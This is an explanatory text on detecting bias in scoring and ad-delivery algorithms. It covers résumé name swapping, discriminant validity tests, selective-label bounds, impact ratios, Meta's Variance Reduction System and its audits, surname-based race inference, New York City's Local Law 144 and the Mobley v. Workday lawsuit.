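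Changing the name on a résumé is easy, but many other details can signal gender. Isley and colleagues also changed family words such as "son" and job titles such as "waitress". They took each new name from a past applicant from the same country, so that the swap wouldn't change the applicant's apparent nationality.

For a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, they prove that the average gap between the two versions is

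gap = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + …,

where each s is the average amount by which the swap changes an input, and each w is the weight the model gives that input.

Suppose a model takes half a star off any résumé containing the word "women's", and the swap adds that word to 10% of résumés. The word then contributes only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 stars to the average gap. The average gap can therefore be small even when the model penalizes a few people heavily, so the largest individual changes are worth checking too.

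The test misses bias from any input the swap doesn't change, because that input's s is zero and it adds nothing to the gap, however large its weight. At Amazon, the test would have caught the penalty on "women's" but probably missed the preference for verbs like "executed", which few testers would think to change.

The test would have found no problem with the healthcare score. The gap would have been exactly zero, because race wasn't an input and a list of diagnoses and costs has no name or pronoun to swap.

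If the test does find a gap, possible causes include biased labels and omitted-variable bias. Isley and colleagues checked for omitted-variable bias by giving their text-based model more information about applicants, including their past academic performance. The model's slight preference for women almost disappeared. Admissions officers also gave similar scores to men and women who were similar on the team's rubric, with a difference of 0.17 points that could be due to chance, so the officers probably weren't favouring women.

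Amazon's team could also have tested whether adding relevant qualifications to the model removed the penalty on the word "women's". If it had, missing information would have been a better explanation for the penalty than unfair hiring decisions.

### Does the score predict something it shouldn't?

Amanda Coston, a statistician, proposed a more formal test in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. "Discriminant validity" is a term from psychology, where a questionnaire about depression, for example, should measure depression better than it measures anxiety. In Coston's version, the developer names one or more acceptable stand-ins for the target, such as grades, and something the score should not measure, such as race. The developer then checks whether the score predicts the acceptable stand-ins better than it predicts what it should not measure.

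With several acceptable outcomes, it works like this:

1. Set aside part of the test data and use it to convert the score into a probability for each outcome, including the forbidden one.
2. For each person in the rest of the data, calculate a penalty for each outcome. A common choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened.
3. Rank each person's penalties from smallest to largest.
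4. Average the rank of the forbidden outcome over everyone. With three acceptable outcomes and one forbidden one, the average would be 2.5 if the score predicted them all equally well.
5. Shuffle each person's penalties among the outcomes many times, and count how often the shuffled average is at least as high as the real one.

If that rarely happens, the score passes. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the score may be flawed or the sample may be too small. A developer who tests several models or attributes has to apply a stricter standard, because otherwise one of them could pass by luck.

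Coston tried the test on data about US law students. The model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam.

The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of the students. It did not pass for race, recorded as white or non-white, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of them. Neither did a second model, trained in a way meant to hide race.

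These results on race are less alarming than they look, because 93% of the people in the data were white. Even if a score had nothing to do with race, step 1 would give everyone a 93% probability of being white, and the penalty for each white student would be −ln(0.93), or about 0.07. A 50–50 guess about whether someone's grades are above the median has a penalty of 0.69. For 93% of the students, race would therefore seem easier to predict than first-year grades. Coston includes step 1 to keep differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, but it doesn't remove this distortion.

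The AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, so it is a useful second check. For the first model it was 89% for race, 76% for passing the bar and 63% for first-year grades, which supports the concern about race. The second model is harder to judge. Its scores correlated less with race (0.10) than with the acceptable outcomes (0.14 to 0.21), so it may have failed the test largely because a high proportion of the students were white.

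Coston also tested whether COMPAS scores predicted re-arrest better than they predicted being under 25 or being Black. The scores failed both tests, though only narrowly for race. The AUC was 70% for re-arrest, 69% for being under 25 and 68% for being Black, so COMPAS identified young defendants about as well as it identified those who would be re-arrested. Even passing both tests would not have shown that re-arrest is a good measure of reoffending.

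For the healthcare score, naming race as the forbidden outcome would probably have missed the problem. The average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile of risk and the average white patient at the 50th, so the score alone is a poor predictor of race. A better test would name high cost as the forbidden outcome and poor health as the acceptable one, and a score trained on cost would probably fail it. Defining each outcome as the worst 3% of patients would also make the two equally common, which avoids the distortion in the law school data. But a developer who thought of testing health against cost would already have noticed the problem without running the test.

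The test could also have missed Amazon's penalty on résumés containing the word "women's". If few résumés did, the scores might have predicted sex only weakly overall.

### Putting limits on missing outcomes

The COMPAS test covered only defendants who were free to be arrested again. Employers face the same selective labels problem. A developer can still work out the best and worst possible cases.

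Suppose a model recommends 100 men and 100 women from a firm's past applicants. The firm had hired 80 of the men, of whom 56 did well, and 40 of the women, of whom 30 did well.

| | Success rate among those hired | If everyone else had failed | If everyone else had succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 70% | 56% | 76% |
| Women | 75% | 30% | 90% |

The data can't show whether the model works better for women or for men, because the possible range of its performance for women contains the whole range for men. Based on only the people the firm hired, the model looks slightly better at choosing women.

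The developer can narrow the range by assuming, much as Li's team did, that the people with known outcomes are typical of everyone with the same inputs. If the firm hired one in five applicants with a certain kind of résumé, each person hired counts five times. This method fails if recruiters noticed something that the data don't record, or if the firm never hired anyone with that kind of résumé.

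Some comparisons don't need this assumption. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) examine whether another rule could make fewer mistakes for both groups without widening the gap in their selection rates. They prove that if the available data show that the current rule isn't among the best possible, they can construct a single replacement that is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

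Suppose a model, tested on past applicants, rejects everyone with a certain kind of résumé, 50 men and 50 women. The firm had hired 45 people from each group, and 40 of those 45 did well. However the five it turned down in each group would have done, accepting all 100 would be right for at least 40 of the 50 people in each group, while rejecting them all would be right for at most 10. If equal numbers of men and women applied to the firm overall, accepting these applicants would also leave the gap in selection rates unchanged.

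This matters because, under US law, a hiring practice that disadvantages a group can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. But Liu and colleagues' work was still theoretical in October 2026, with software and real applications in development, so it's unclear how often the available data will be enough.

The limits are likely to be very wide in hiring, since the company that Li's team studied hired only 0.6% of its applicants. They would also be wide for ads, because a platform records clicks only from people who saw the ad, but it can easily solve this by showing some ads to a random sample of users. The healthcare developers had cost data on everyone, so they would have needed this method only for outcomes such as blood test results, which many patients don't have.

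### Why selection rates can mislead

A simpler and more common check is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. US employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The calculation requires only the decisions and each person's group.

In the healthcare study, the 0.8 rule would have wrongly suggested that the score disadvantaged white patients rather than Black patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those the score selected automatically. Since 3% of all patients were selected, the selection rates were about 4.5% for Black patients and 2.8% for white patients. The impact ratio for white patients was therefore about 0.63, below the 0.8 threshold.

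The score excluded Black patients who were sicker than some of the white patients it selected. Black patients were selected at 1.6 times the rate of white patients, but they had so much more illness that this rate was still too low. In the swapping simulation by Obermeyer and colleagues, the Black share of selected patients rose at every cutoff above the 50th percentile.

In the team's own models, the ratio of Black to white selection rates depended strongly on the label. If Black patients were also 11.9% of the test data, the ratio was about 1.2 for the model trained on total cost and about 2.7 for the one trained on chronic conditions. Determining which model is right also requires some information about how sick the patients were.

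The impact ratio can also raise a false alarm. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are suitable for a job, and a firm selects exactly those 70 people. The impact ratio for women is 0.75, although the firm has made no mistakes.

Selection rates are more useful when there is good reason to think the groups are equally qualified, or for comparing a model with the process it would replace. If a firm's recruiters interview 30% of female applicants and its new model would select 10% of the same women, the firm should find out why before using the model.

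### When data on groups or outcomes are missing

Developers can run some tests even if they don't know their users' race or sex, or have no unbiased outcome to test against. They often raise these problems as objections to testing, and both do make it harder.

| Test | Needs each person's group? | Needs an outcome besides the label? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing target and label on paper | No | No |
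| Checking several outcomes | Yes | Yes |
| Training on other labels | Yes, to compare who is selected | Yes |
| Predicting the protected attribute | Yes | No |
| Swapping group signals | No | No |
| Discriminant validity | Yes, if the forbidden outcome is a protected attribute | No, but it helps |
| Limits on missing outcomes | Yes | No, but some outcomes must be known |

A developer can leave race out of a model's inputs and still keep it in a separate file for testing. That file doesn't need to cover everyone. If the number of chronic conditions per patient has a standard deviation of three, a sample of about 140 Black and 140 white patients with scores near the cutoff would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one condition. The gap in the healthcare study was that size.

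Some developers could get data on race or sex if they tried. The manufacturer of the healthcare score compared Black and white patients in its national records after Obermeyer and colleagues showed it the problem. Others could ask a sample of users for this information, though the people who answer may not be typical. Guessing race from names and addresses is cheaper but introduces errors, such as the undercount of Black voters in North Carolina.

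The lack of an unbiased outcome is harder to deal with, but a developer can compare groups on several imperfect outcomes, preferably ones with different faults. A hospital might use costs, diagnoses, blood tests and patients' own reports of their symptoms. If the groups look equal on one outcome and unequal on another, at least one of the outcomes is misleading, and the developer can look into why. Equal results on every outcome are reassuring only to the extent that the outcomes don't share a fault.

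Sometimes an organization can collect a better measure of the outcome for a small number of people. A hospital could offer blood tests to a random sample of its patients, including those who rarely visit. An employer could interview a random sample of the applicants its model would reject. St George's could have removed the names from a few hundred applications and asked a second panel to grade them.

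## Audits from outside after a model is in use

Once a model is in use, most people with a reason to check it are outsiders. They can sometimes choose its inputs and see its outputs, as Collier did at St George's, but they rarely see the label or the training data.

Auditors who see only a system's inputs and outputs can find that it treats groups differently, but they can rarely tell why. If a résumé tool marks down résumés containing the word "women's", they can't tell whether it was trained on a biased label, which would need replacing, or lacks data on a relevant qualification, which would need adding as an input.

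Researchers who audit ad delivery see even less, because platforms give advertisers only totals, such as the number of people in each region who saw an ad. Like Ali's team, they usually run two ads at the same time for the same audience. This can show that the platform's software handled the ads differently, but not why.

### Ads for colleges

In 2023, Meta began correcting the delivery of housing, job and credit ads in the United States. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, tested ads for colleges, which the correction didn't cover.

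Black students make up 25% of the student body at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The team paired three for-profit colleges with three public colleges that also offered part-time online degrees and admitted at least roughly half of their applicants. It ran each pair of ads for 24 hours, at $50 an ad, targeting equal numbers of Black and white voters in North Carolina. Like Ali's team, it inferred race from the region where people saw the ad and repeated every test with the regions swapped.

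The table shows how many percentage points larger the Black share of the audience was for the for-profit college's ad. Each cell gives the results for the original and the swapped regions.

| For-profit college (Black share of students) | Public college (Black share of students) | Neutral ads | Ads in the colleges' own style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strayer (79%) | Colorado State (7%) | 6 and 7 | 10 and 11 |
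| American InterContinental (29%) | Fort Hays State (2%) | 3 and 2 | 12 and 13 |
| Monroe (42%) | Arizona State (7%) | 4 and 5 | 9 and 12 |

To decide which gaps could be chance, the researchers divided each gap D by its standard error:

Z = D ÷ √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s is the Black share of both audiences combined and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who saw each ad. They counted a gap as significant if Z was above 1.64. With about 1,900 people per ad and s near one half, that takes a gap of about 2.7 points. Only the two-point gap fell short.

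The neutral ads showed a campus or a logo. For the other set, the researchers used ads that the colleges had run. The for-profit colleges' ads had more Black faces than white ones, and the public colleges' ads had more white faces, so the researchers picked an ad with a typical face for each college. The gaps were wider with these ads in every pair. The colleges share responsibility for the increase because they chose the photographs.

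The team also advertised three for-profit colleges that, according to a government list, authorities had sued or fined for deceptive marketing, and paired each with another college. The audience for DeVry University's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. The gap was significant in two of the three pairs.

In the job and housing tests, the worry was that people would miss an opportunity. Extra ads from for-profit colleges may instead harm the people who see them, because students at these colleges default on their loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere.

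The most likely explanation is that Meta's software learned from earlier responses. For-profit colleges have long aimed their advertising at racial minorities, so Black users have had more chances to click on it. If the software learned from those clicks, its predictions may be accurate, and the skew would be historical bias. But the software may also exaggerate the difference, or Black users may know these colleges' names better. The audit can't distinguish between these possibilities.

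Under the US legal doctrine of "disparate impact", a company may have to justify a large enough difference in outcomes, whatever its cause. Imana and colleagues argue that the doctrine may make Meta liable for education ads, but no court has decided that.

### Meta's settlement and its measure of variance

An agreement between Meta and the US government led to continuous measurement of the skew in housing ads. On 21 June 2022 the government sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms for housing ads relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, and the two sides settled at once. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time, gave up one of its targeting tools and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). The case was the government's first against algorithmic bias under that act, according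 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

The system compares two sets of percentages for each ad. A group's delivered share is its share of the times the ad appeared on someone's screen, which advertisers call impressions. Its eligible share comes from everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any ad on Meta. It is the group's share of all the ad impressions those people received in the past 30 days. The variance is

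½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|,

with the sum taken over the groups. If the eligible shares of men and women are 50% and 50%, and the delivered shares are 40% and 60%, the variance is ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. This means that a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible shares. (Statisticians use the word "variance" for something else.)

The baseline depends on how many ads each group normally sees. If an advertiser selects equal numbers of men and women, but the women receive 60% of all ad impressions, an ad has zero variance when women get 60% of its impressions.

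Meta calculates variance separately for sex and for race (Black, Hispanic, white or other), so it can miss uneven delivery to combinations of the two. For example, an audience might have equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, all equally active. An ad that went half to white women and half to Black men would have zero variance on both measures, though no Black woman saw it. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) lists the lack of protection for such combinations among the system's faults.

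The measure helps regulators because it doesn't require anyone to know the cause of a skew. The variance is the same whether women missed an ad because the model predicted few clicks or because shops outbid the advertiser, and Meta has to reduce it in either case.

### How the system changes bids

VRS changes an ad's bid in the auction. After the ad starts running, the system counts impressions by group, adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy, and calculates the variance. When the ad next has a chance to appear to a user, a model sets a multiplier that raises or lowers the bid.

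In the earlier example of two job ads, Maria saw the nursery's ad because it was worth $0.07 and the builder's was worth $0.03. The builder's total was a 1% chance of a click times a $2 bid, plus $0.01 for ad quality. If the system multiplied the bid by four, the builder's ad would be worth 1% × $8 + $0.01 = $0.09, and Maria would see it instead.

The model that chooses the direction receives the ad's latest variance and a list of numbers summarising the user, but not the user's sex or race. It learns from past data which change is likely to help. This can only work if the summary carries some information about the user's group. VRS therefore seems to depend on proxy inputs, the same kind of information that lets a delivery model treat groups differently.

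### What the paid reviewer can verify

The settlement requires a reviewer, whom Meta selects and pays with the Justice Department's approval. The reviewer is the consulting firm Guidehouse. Every four months it receives Meta's figures for each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, recalculates the variance, and checks how many ads have a variance below the limits of 10% and 5%.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers January to April 2024. These are the results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

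| Variance | Share of ads required | Share of ads achieved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Guidehouse's results matched Meta's exactly, which shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly. But Guidehouse used totals that Meta had prepared and ran no ads of its own, so the match doesn't show that the underlying counts were right. Guidehouse also received no information about what the system cost advertisers.

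The reviews have uncovered problems in Meta's calculations. Guidehouse built an artificial dataset to test them, and questions about the results led Meta to discover that some of its samples of eligible users were too small. Meta fixed this in January 2024. Guidehouse also found that Meta had left out some ads because advertisers had marked them as both housing and something else, such as credit. Guidehouse concluded that neither problem had caused Meta to miss its targets.

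The targets leave room for evasion because an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Meta is allowed to leave 19% of the larger housing ads above the 10% limit for race. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, estimate the possible effect using about 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions in total. If the same rule applied to these ads and the exempt 19% were the largest, those exempt ads would account for 79% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta has exploited this, but no one could detect it from the reviewer's figures without comparing large ads with small ones.

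### An independent test of the system

Imana's team also tested VRS by buying ads. Meta turns the system on when an advertiser declares that an ad is about housing, apparently even if the declaration is false. The researchers could therefore run the same ad twice, once with the housing label and once without.

The audit used ads for six things: a hair product associated with Black women, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and had equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. With three repetitions, and separate tests for race and sex, this made 36 pairs of ads.

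Without VRS, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 race tests. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 ads without VRS, so there was less to correct.

The researchers couldn't see the eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of the ads that ran with VRS. This is somewhat circular, because ads tend to be close to their own average. But the estimates, 42% Black and 45% male, were also close to the makeup of the audience Meta had matched to accounts. Meta had matched more of the white people and women on the researchers' lists, and the matched audience was about 43% Black and 45% male. The finding that VRS reduces variance is therefore probably sound.

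Along with this improvement, the ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. Advertisers are not told about this extra cost. In four of six tests with the hair product, the ad reached fewer people in both of the groups compared. Philosophers call this "levelling down", making groups more equal by giving the better-off group less without giving anyone more.

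The settlement allows this because it counts impressions, not people. Imana and colleagues give an extreme example in which 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the variance is zero.

These were small, short campaigns in one state, and the extra cost could be different for a large advertiser. The researchers also had to show the two copies of an ad to separate audiences so that the copies wouldn't compete with each other, and rivals may have been bidding more for one audience than the other. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because they repeated each test on three random samples.

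VRS may have helped job ads much less than housing ads. Meta extended it to employment and credit ads voluntarily, without agreeing to any targets. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as housing, its audience was 43–44% Black, compared with 55–60% under an employment or credit label and 60–65% with no label. They tested only one product, which would be unusual in a job ad, but the results suggest that the voluntary version, which applies to the kind of ad Ali's team studied, was weaker.

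The researchers then tested a simpler approach, splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under VRS. In the vast majority of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person.

This is good evidence that VRS costs more than it needs to. However, employers and landlords can't split their budgets this way themselves, because Meta doesn't let advertisers choose an audience by sex for these ads. Meta would have to do it for them. An equal split of money also won't produce equal audiences if one group costs more to reach. At $10 per thousand men and $12.50 per thousand women, spending $5 on each group reaches 500 men and 400 women.

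### Meta's account and the system's status in 2026

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) presents VRS as a step towards distributing ads more equitably, and stresses that an independent reviewer verified its compliance with the agreed standards. The researchers' results are consistent with that verification, since VRS did reduce the variance of ads labelled as housing, but they object that the standards measure the wrong thing.

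It is unclear whether Meta still uses the system. The Justice Department said in January 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026, and there seems to be no public account of what happened afterwards. The department's case page lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last from late 2024.

Meta's separate limits on targeting have stayed in place since the oversight ended. In June 2026 Meta's instructions for software developers still restricted the choice of age, sex and location for housing, employment and financial ads. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded a minor edit to Meta's page on these categories in September. But the 2019 experiments showed that limits on targeting don't prevent skew in delivery, so these pages aren't evidence that VRS is still running.

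### Guessing race from a surname and an address

Both VRS and budget splitting require knowing which group each user belongs to. Meta users state their own sex, but Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding.

The method combines a person's surname and address. Suppose 20% of a country's people are Black and the rest are white, and 40% of people with a certain surname are Black. For someone with that name, the odds of being Black are 2 to 3. If the person lives in a district that is half Black, the odds rise to 8 to 3, a probability of about 73%, because Black people are four times as likely as white people to live there. If the district is 20% Black, like the country as a whole, the address adds no information and the probability stays at 40%.

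Meta assigns a person to a group when the probability reaches 50%. Under that rule, everyone with this surname in the second district would count as white, though 40% of them are Black. The commercial voter file in North Carolina misclassified many Black voters in a similar way.

These errors make skew look smaller than it is. Suppose a fifth of the people labelled Black are really white, and a fifth of those labelled white are really Black. One ad in a pair reaches an audience that is 54% Black, and the other reaches one that is 46% Black. An auditor who relies on the labels will measure about 52.4% and 47.6%, so the gap shrinks from 8 points to 4.8. With 400 people per ad, the chance of finding a significant gap falls from about 73% to 39%.

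*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) analyses how errors in inferred race affect audits and proposes a correction. An auditor first measures how often the inferences are wrong among people whose race is known, then uses those error rates to adjust the results. With simulated ads, the correction detected skew that the ordinary test had missed. It should work in practice if the error rates are similar among the people who see the ads, but the auditor can't check that directly.

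The same errors affect VRS, because it balances an ad's audience using Meta's labels, which can be wrong. If those labels were as inaccurate as the ones in the example, an ad with a measured variance of 10% would have a true variance of nearly 17%. Nobody outside Meta knows the actual error rate or whether VRS allows for it. Guidehouse found, using artificial data, that the results were sensitive to the 50% cutoff, but it accepted the cutoff because it is standard practice.

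### Users whose group is unknown

Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and lets advertisers target men or women but not the unknown group by itself. Users in the unknown group may be more likely to be poor, since poor people leave fewer traces online, or to be non-binary. An advertiser who buys separate campaigns for men and women would miss everyone in this group.

This mattered to a US state agency that advertised help for small businesses and wanted to reach men and women equally. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied its Google Search campaigns. They then replaced each campaign with four versions, aimed at men, women, men plus users of unknown gender, and women plus users of unknown gender. The table shows men's share, excluding users of unknown gender, in the campaign set to maximize clicks.

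| Targeting | Men's share of spending | Men's share of impressions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone (original campaign) | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| Men and women separately | 49.9% | 52.2% |
| Each sex plus unknown users | 53.2% | 54.7% |

Equal spending on men and women didn't produce equal impressions, because women cost more to reach. Adding the unknown users made the campaigns cheaper per impression than separate targeting, but it barely changed who saw the ads. The 54.7% figure has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so it is indistinguishable from the original 55.0%.

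In the agency's other campaign, which sought people who would use the website, men originally received 48.6% of impressions. Their share was 52.6% with separate targeting and 49.4% when the campaign included unknown users. The new campaigns also ran for six weeks in winter and the original ones from April to November, so the season may explain some of the differences.

Corpus and Koenecke found that separate targeting cost more than leaving the ads untargeted. This is consistent with the finding that splitting a budget is cheaper than VRS, since they compared it with making no correction. Advertisers should still expect to pay something for a more equal audience, even with the cheaper method.

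### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so there is a separate figure for Black women, unlike under VRS. The city doesn't allow auditors to guess an applicant's missing race or sex. This avoids the errors of surname methods, but leaving those applicants out may make the sample unrepresentative. Auditors must report how many they left out for this reason.

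The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Impact ratios also don't account for how qualified each group's applicants are.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the highest scorers. In the earlier example of two groups with the same average score but different spreads, half of each group scored above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. With a cutoff at the 97th percentile, the tool selected 3.0% of one group and 0.9% of the other, a ratio of 0.3.

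The rules also let auditors combine records from several employers that use the same tool. One hypothetical tool selects women at half the rate of men for two kinds of job.

| | Men selected | Women selected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse jobs | 120 of 200 (60%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| Office jobs | 80 of 800 (10%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Combined | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |

In the combined figures, men seem disadvantaged, because most of the women applied for the jobs that were easier to get.

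Many employers may not have to publish an audit, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement, for example when its output outweighs every other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell from that alone whether the company is breaking the law or has no tool that the law covers.

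The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. They also made test calls to the city's helpline, and operators sent 75% of the calls about these tools to the wrong place. Such errors seriously weaken a system that relies heavily on complaints, especially as rejected applicants seldom know that software assessed them.

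### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit can uncover evidence that these audits can't, because a court can order a company to disclose it. One closely watched hiring case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley brought in federal court in California in 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, claims he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time.

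According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. That is reasonable evidence that no person read the application, but not that the software was biased. A rejection that fast can also come from a simple rule set by the employer, such as rejecting anyone without a particular licence.

The plaintiffs challenge several tools. One, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting. The plaintiffs allege that another, the Workday Assessment Connector, learns from employers' choices and recommends fewer people from groups that an employer has tended to reject. If so, it would have the same fault as the program at St George's. The case also covers features from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024.

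In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. She allowed the claims about the software's effects to continue, on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. She made a preliminary finding that the applicants had enough in common to bring the claim together, but didn't decide whether the tools were biased.

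By November 2026 the collective had more than 15,000 members, according to court filings. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions, because its customers choose their own criteria and decide whom to hire. This may be a good legal defence, but it doesn't rule out bias, since a tool that only ranks applicants can still determine which applications a recruiter reads.

New York's audits would be little help to the collective because they don't cover age. A simple count of rejections would be little help either, because older applicants may apply for more senior jobs, which have fewer openings. The plaintiffs need to compare people with similar qualifications who applied for similar jobs. They would also need to know which inputs the tools used. A graduation year or a long work history can reveal an applicant's age, but experience is also a legitimate qualification for many jobs.

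As of November 2026, no court had found that Workday's tools were biased.
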